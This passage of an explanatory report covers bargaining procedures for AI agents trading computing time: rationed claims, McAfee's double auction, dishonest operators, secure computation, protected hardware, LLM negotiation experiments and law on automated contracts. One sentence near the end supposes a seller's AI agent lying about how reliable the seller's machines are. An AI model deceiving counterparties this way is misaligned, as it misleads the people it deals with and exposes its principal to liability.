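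The quota hurts an agent whose figures don't fit it. A seller with a cost of 80 on six blocks out of ten has to claim a cost of 0 on one of them, and sells it at a loss. Such mismatches become rarer only slowly as the number of blocks grows. If both agents are as honest as the quota allows, the expected gain is about 30 dollars per block with 10 blocks, 33.41 with 100 and 34.50 with 1,000. It takes about 90 blocks to beat the best procedure for a single block. Cohn's *A note on linked bargaining* allows a richer set of claims, which makes the loss shrink exponentially.

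An agent may be allowed to withdraw from the whole arrangement, but not from single trades. If the seller could refuse a trade after seeing the price, it would claim a cost of 80 on its cheap blocks and 0 on its expensive ones, which it would then refuse to sell. That would earn it $22.50 per block instead of $17.50.

The designer must also know how often each figure occurs. If the seller's cost is 80 dollars on 60 percent of blocks in the long run, the quota forces it to claim a cost of 0 on one block in ten and lose an average of 50 dollars each time, no matter how many blocks there are.

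The deals needn't take place at the same time. If both agents are patient, each can receive a stock of claims for the year and use them as deals arise. An agent with few claims left may have to make one that doesn't fit the deal, so the operator should watch the last weeks of the year.

Rationing also works where agents can't pay each other. Suppose two departments decide two yes-or-no questions, and each cares strongly or weakly about each question with equal probability. With separate votes, they toss a coin whenever they disagree, so the department that cares less gets its way half of the time. If each must mark exactly one question as important, and a disagreement goes to the department that marked it, this happens only a quarter of the time. (If both or neither marked it, they still toss a coin.)

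### Bring in more buyers and sellers

Competition discourages exaggeration, so it reduces the loss without subsidies or compulsion. Cramton and colleagues cite a calculation by Gresik and Satterthwaite for evenly spread values. With six buyers and six sellers, each trading one unit, the best voluntary procedure reaches 99.31 percent of the first best, compared with 84.4 percent for a single pair. The first best also rises, from 16.67 to 23.08 dollars per pair, because high-value buyers more often find low-cost sellers.

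Preston McAfee's 1992 double auction is a simple procedure for such a market. Suppose four buyers report values of 90, 70, 55 and 30 dollars, and four sellers report costs of 20, 40, 50 and 60 dollars. The total gain is largest, at 105 dollars, when the three highest-value buyers trade with the three lowest-cost sellers.

The auction first tries a price of 45 dollars, halfway between the figures of the fourth pair, 30 and 60, which should not trade. This is too low for the third seller, whose cost is 50, so the auction drops the third pair and uses its figures as prices. The two remaining buyers pay 55 dollars each, the two remaining sellers receive 50 each, and the operator keeps the 10-dollar difference. The 5 dollars of gain from the third pair's trade is lost. If the fourth buyer had reported 45 instead of 30, the trial price would have been 52.50 dollars, and all three pairs would have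 traded at it.

The prices always come from traders that don't trade, so no trader can get a better price by misreporting. At worst, the auction gives up the least valuable trade. With 100 evenly spread buyers and 100 sellers, that trade is worth about 1.50 dollars on average, out of a total gain of 2,488 dollars. The traders may lose more than that, because the operator keeps the difference between the buyers' price and the sellers' price. If 49 pairs trade and the difference is 1.50 dollars, the operator collects 73.50 dollars.

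A sponsor could buy full efficiency in such a market for little money. Le and colleagues give the total subsidy that a large market needs as

q/(f + g),

where q is the share of buyers that trade at the competitive price, and f and g are the densities of value and cost at that price. For the block of computing time, the competitive price is 50 dollars, half of the buyers trade, and both densities are 0.01 per dollar, so the total is 25 dollars. It stays near 25 however many traders join. With 100 on each side, that is about 1 percent of the gains.

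A larger market helps only if its traders can replace one another, so it doesn't help when a project needs the consent of particular homeowners. Even a hundred sellers may bargain like a few if most of them use the same pricing agent or their agents coordinate. The operator pays to bring the traders together, and sellers that used to face isolated buyers lose some of their profit to competition.

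### Comparing the remedies

The choice depends mostly on what the designer controls. A company can assign ownership and compel its departments, while an open marketplace usually has to rely on competition or a subsidy. The dollar figures are for the running example, except those for rationed claims, which are for the case with two possible figures on each side.

| Remedy | Requirement | Gain | Typical failure |
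|---|---|---|---|
| Outside money | A sponsor that pays up to $16.67 per encounter | From $14.06 to as much as $16.67 | Agents collude or invent deals to collect the subsidy |
| Compulsory participation | Power over both sides, and known odds | From $14.06 to $16.67 | Traders that expect to lose find a way out |
| Early signature | A contract that both sides sign before they know their figures | From $14.06 to $16.67 | One side already knows that it will do badly |
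| Shared ownership | Two owners that can both use the good and hold 21 to 79% each | The full $16.67 | The shares are too unequal, or a sole owner won't give any up |
| Rationed claims | Many independent deals between the same agents, and known frequencies | From $33.33 per block to $34.50 with 1,000 blocks | The quota doesn't fit, or agents can refuse single trades |
| Many traders | Interchangeable goods and independent competitors | From 84.4% of the first best to 99.3% with six a side | The traders coordinate |

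## Make the procedure trustworthy and its outcome binding

The gains calculated so far depend on an operator that follows the rules and on agents that carry out the result. But an operator that sees both agents' figures can use them for its own profit, and a seller can drop a deal when a better customer appears. Agents that expect either problem will bargain more cautiously from the start.

### An operator that misreports bids

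Suppose the seller's agent asks for $45 and the buyer's agent offers $55. The halfway rule sets the price at $50. An operator that talks to each agent separately can tell the buyer that the seller asked for $55, and tell the seller that the buyer offered $45. The buyer then pays $55, the seller receives $45, and the operator keeps $10. Neither agent can detect this, because an honest operator could have quoted each agent the same price.

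In the straight-line equilibrium, this trick would earn the operator an average of 4.69 dollars per encounter, a third of the total gain. If the agents expected the trick, they would shade their bids more. The buyer would offer half its value plus 16.67 dollars, and the seller would ask half its cost plus 33.33 dollars. They would trade only when the value exceeded the cost by at least 33.33 dollars. The total gain would fall from 14.06 to 12.35 dollars, of which the operator would keep 2.47.

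Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, study operators that break the rules only in ways no single participant can detect. They call a procedure credible if the operator can't gain by doing so. One of their examples is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who offers $100 and is charged $99 can't tell whether anyone really bid $99. They also quote a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full mail bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

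The same weakness affects McAfee's double auction. In the earlier example, the operator should charge two buyers 55 dollars each and pay two sellers 50 each, which leaves it 10 dollars. It could instead charge each buyer 69 and pay each seller 41, and keep 56.

Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction that maximises the seller's revenue can have any two of these properties but not all three: it is credible, it finishes in one round, and honesty is every bidder's best policy. They assume that only the winner pays and that bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution. A first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid, is credible and takes one round, but bidders bid less than their true values. An ascending auction is credible and rewards honesty, but takes many rounds.

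An ascending auction discourages the auctioneer from inventing bids because it doesn't know how much higher the last bidder would go. Suppose a seller with a cost of 0 starts the price at 50 dollars, and the second-to-last bidder drops out at 60. The remaining bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from 60 to 100. The auctioneer can sell at 60 for certain. If it invents a rival and pushes the price to 70, the bidder stays in only 75 percent of the time, so the auctioneer expects 52.50 dollars. In a one-round auction, it would already have read the bidder's bid of 90 and could charge 89 without risk.

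It is harder to prevent a seller from cheating when only the seller knows its cost. In *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) find that even the revenue-maximising first-price auction is no longer credible in this case, though an ascending auction still can be.

Two agents that bargain over computing time can use simpler protections. If the price is posted where both can see it, the operator can't misreport it. If bids are sealed, each agent can sign its number digitally, and the operator must pass on both signed numbers after a trade. This reveals nothing new to either agent, because a buyer that offered 55 and pays the midpoint price of 50 can already work out that the ask was 45.

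### Secure computation

Signatures don't prevent leaks. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) retells how Goethe tried to find out what a publisher would pay for one of his poems. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price and invited the publisher to make an offer. If the offer was below the minimum, there would be no sale. Otherwise, the publisher would get the poem at the minimum price. The publisher therefore had no reason to offer less than the poem was worth to him. But the lawyer told him the minimum, and he offered exactly that.

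Secure multi-party computation replaces the lawyer with several computers that calculate with secret numbers that none of them can read. Suppose the buyer's value is 70 dollars and the seller's cost is 30. The buyer splits 70 into 431 and −361 and sends one part to each of two servers. The seller splits 30 into −112 and 142 and does the same. The first server subtracts the seller's part from the buyer's and gets 543, and the second gets −503. These add up to 40, the gain from trade, although neither server received the value or the cost. Real protocols choose the parts so that each looks completely random. They also keep the 40 hidden and reveal only whether to trade and at what price.

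The principals must still trust the servers not to pool their parts. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues warn in *NDAI Agreements* (2025) that those who hold the parts may collude or use their position to demand a share of the deal. Two agents can also run the calculation between themselves, but then whichever learns the result first may be able to disconnect before the other learns it. No protocol can hide what the result implies. In the straight-line equilibrium, a buyer that can work out that the seller asked 45 also knows that the seller's cost is 30.

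### Hidden rules with a proof

Sometimes the operator has private information to protect. A seller with a cost of $30 that makes a single offer asks for $65, and a buyer that knows the range of possible values can work backward from the offer to the cost. Canetti and colleagues show how the seller can commit to a price without disclosing it, using zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true and reveal nothing else.

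1. The seller publishes a coded version of its rule, which it can't change later, together with a proof that the rule rewards honesty and that nobody loses by taking part.
2. The buyer reports its value.
3. The seller announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the coded rule. If the buyer reported less than 65 dollars, it learns only that the price was higher.

If the sale goes through, the buyer sees the price of 65 and can infer the cost. The seller also learns the buyer's value, so the method protects whoever writes the rule but not the agents that report information under it. The method's guarantees assume that the other side's computers can't solve mathematical problems such as factoring large numbers, and would fail if somebody found a fast way to solve them. A missing or false proof exposes a cheating seller, but someone else has to impose the penalty.

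This suits a marketplace or large buyer that wants to keep its pricing formula secret but prove that it applies the formula as promised.

### Meeting inside protected hardware

Inventors have a different problem, because an investor won't pay for an idea before seeing it and no longer needs to pay afterward. Stephenson and colleagues propose that both sides send AI agents into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read.

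Suppose an invention is worth 100,000 dollars with the investor's help and 40,000 without it. The inventor's agent reveals the invention inside the protected hardware, and the investor's agent examines it. If they split the extra 60,000 dollars equally, the price is 70,000. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either refuses, the program deletes everything. Without such protection, the inventor in the model reveals nothing and is left with 40,000 dollars.

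Both sides have to trust the hardware, which attackers have broken before. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among chips from several providers, so that stealing it requires several providers to collude. This protects secrets only up to a certain value, because colluders gain more from stealing a more valuable secret while the penalty stays the same.

The agents may also make mistakes. A budget cap limits how much the investor's agent can overpay, and a minimum price lets the inventor's agent reject offers that are too low. In one calculation, random payment errors eliminate the investor's profit when they reach 40 percent of the highest possible value of an invention, or 60 percent with a budget cap.

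### Why the second best stays where it is

Secure computation, hidden rules and protected hardware are ways to build the perfect third party that the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem already assumes. They can save the 4.69 dollars that a dishonest operator would take, but they can't raise the expected gain above 14.06 dollars, because agents can still gain by misreporting their figures to a sealed chip.

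Stephenson and colleagues get full efficiency because their hardware lets the investor's agent inspect the invention and because everyone knows what share of its value the inventor could earn alone. A seller of computing time has no such object to show, so the hardware would help only if it could read the seller's cost from a source the seller can't alter, such as a signed electricity bill.

### Do agents use the rules as intended?

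Protection is useful only if it changes how the agents behave. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten language models to answer an investor's questions about an invention. Another model scored how much each answer disclosed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The average score was 0.30 when the prompt said there was no protected hardware and 0.45 when it said there was. When a tool also returned a certificate confirming the protection, the average rose only to 0.47. When the check failed, the average dropped to 0.09.

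All ten models disclosed less when the certificate check failed, but a successful check had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed more than twice as much as without the certificate, while GPT-4o disclosed 71 percent less. Bottazzi and Park did not use real protected hardware, and a model may hold back for reasons unrelated to security. Still, an unproven claim in the prompt was enough to raise disclosure by almost half. A principal's ordinary software should therefore check the certificate and pass the secret to the agent only if the check succeeds.

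In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Wael Albayaydh and Rui Zhao tested how well two small language models follow negotiation rules. They built software that checks each message before the other agent reads it. The software returns messages that break the rules, such as an offer after the deadline, and flags suspicious ones, such as an offer that is worse for the sender than its previous one. It still lets through misleading sentences that are in the correct format.

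In the bargaining task, two copies of the same model divided two goods, 100 units of each, that they valued differently. An even split of both goods yields 75 percent of the best possible total. Each row of the table covers 30 trials.

| Model | Procedure | Agreements | Share of best total, if they agreed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free chat | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
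| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format with checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free chat | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format with checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The checks made the smaller model's results more consistent but didn't clearly improve the average for either model. Two of the smaller model's three apparent failures in free chat were agreements that the scoring software had missed.

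Albayaydh and Zhao also ran a second-price auction with three bidders, using Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.1 8B. Each agent submitted a coded version of its bid and revealed the number later, so it couldn't change the bid in between. The item was worth 90 to the bidder who valued it most and 65 to the next. With both models, the item went to the right bidder in all 30 trials. The winning bid was exactly 90 every time with Llama 4 Scout, but only once with Llama 3.1 8B.

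That contrast exaggerates the difference. Llama 3.1 8B's bids ranged from 75 to 100 and averaged less than one unit below its value. These errors cost it nothing because the next bid was much lower. Against a rival bid of 85, a bid of 75 would have missed a profitable purchase, and against a rival bid of 95, a bid of 100 would have bought the item at a loss. A tester should therefore include close rivals and check the bids as well as the winner.

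A dishonest operator can also take more from an agent that bids honestly. If the agent bids 90 and the next bid is 65, it should pay 65, but the operator could charge it 89.

In a third task, three agents had six rounds to agree on exactly the same division of five jobs, and they succeeded in 1 of 24 trials. A programming mistake gave all the planned conditions the same instructions, and Albayaydh and Zhao ran out of computing quota, so the result doesn't show whether a better procedure would help. Both models ran on one provider's service, and each negotiated only with copies of itself. Still, the auction result is another reason to repeat tests whenever a principal changes its model.

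### Holding the parties to the deal

If a seller has agreed to provide tomorrow's block of computing time for 50 dollars and another customer offers 80, the seller gains 30 dollars by breaking the deal. It will keep the deal if it would otherwise lose a deposit of more than 30 dollars. A third party holds this deposit in escrow until both sides have done their part. An escrow service needs less trust than a mediator because it never has to learn either side's limit.

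Allowing a breach is sometimes better than preventing it. If the block is worth 70 dollars to the original buyer, the new customer values it more. The seller could pay the buyer 20 dollars to cover its lost profit and still gain 10. But only the buyer knows how much it loses, and it would claim more than 20 dollars. Agreeing in advance on a fixed cancellation fee is therefore simpler.

Automatic settlement goes further by having a program carry out the exchange. It works best when both sides' obligations are digital. For example, a ten-hour block of machine time priced at 50 dollars can be split into ten payments of 5 dollars, each of which unlocks one more hour, so neither side risks more than about an hour's worth. Somebody still has to settle disputes about quality, because the program can't easily determine whether slow results are due to the seller's machines or the buyer's code.

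Deposits matter most for contracts that the parties sign before they know their figures, since whoever draws a bad figure would otherwise leave.

### Limits on the agent's authority

A principal can also lose money if its own agent agrees to a bad deal. The most important limits on the agent are a maximum price, a total budget and a list of permitted partners. Like the price checks described earlier, these limits should be enforced in software and not only stated in the agent's prompt.

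European consumers may get a legal right to set such limits under the Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), consumers first using an agent would choose whether to confirm all the contracts it proposes, only some (such as those above a maximum price), or none. If the agent's provider earns a commission on a contract or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation regardless of that choice. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

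If a buyer's agent agrees to pay 50 dollars but the buyer must still approve the deal, only the seller is committed. The buyer can refuse and send its agent back to ask for 45. Sellers that expect this will hold back their lowest price, so a platform should tell both sides before they start whether a person still has to approve the deal. If approval is required only above a certain price, that threshold should stay secret, because a seller that knows it is 60 dollars has a good reason to ask for 59.99.

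### When software makes the contract

In 2024 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can enact. Under its rules, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it or because its terms are in computer code. The parties can agree on how to attribute messages sent by an automated system. If they don't, a message is attributed to whoever uses the system to send such messages, even if the result was unexpected.

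A seller whose agent accepts 45 dollars when it could have got 60 is therefore normally bound. An optional article covers more extreme surprises, such as an agent selling the block for 50 cents instead of 50 dollars. The buyer can't rely on such a deal if the seller could not reasonably have expected it and the buyer knew, or should have known, that the seller didn't expect it. If the buyer's software made the deal alone, courts would have to decide what the buyer "knew".

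The model law also doesn't excuse a party that breaks a legal rule just because an automated system did it, which matters if a seller's agent lies about how reliable the seller's machines are. In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, Mik (2026) agrees with the legal scholar Deborah DeMott that such a system is its user's tool and not an agent in the legal sense. On that view, a firm probably couldn't escape a contract by arguing that its software had exceeded its authority, as it sometimes can with an employee.

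The legal rules for AI agents' contracts are still developing. In July 2026 UNCITRAL told its secretariat to work with the European Law Institute and others on model terms for automated contracts, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026). Kommersant's *Минэкономразвития предложило определить правила заключения сделок ИИ-агентами* (2026) reports that Russia's economy ministry wants to introduce rules for AI agents' deals as a legal experiment. Until such rules are common, a platform's own terms should state which messages are binding offers, who is responsible for each agent and which country's law applies.

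### How much protection to buy

When agents are negotiating a single price, a posted price that both can see is better than secure computation or protected hardware if those cost more than 1.56 dollars per encounter, the same limit that applies to a mediator. Inside one company, a record of all bids and a manager who can punish cheating will usually be enough.

Stronger protection makes sense when a leak would cost far more than a single trade is worth, as with an unpatented invention or a supplier's cost formula. Escrow is useful when one side has to perform before the other and the sum is too small to justify a lawsuit. For a large contract that runs for years, no deposit can cover every way of breaking it, so the parties need a court or an arbitrator that both accept.
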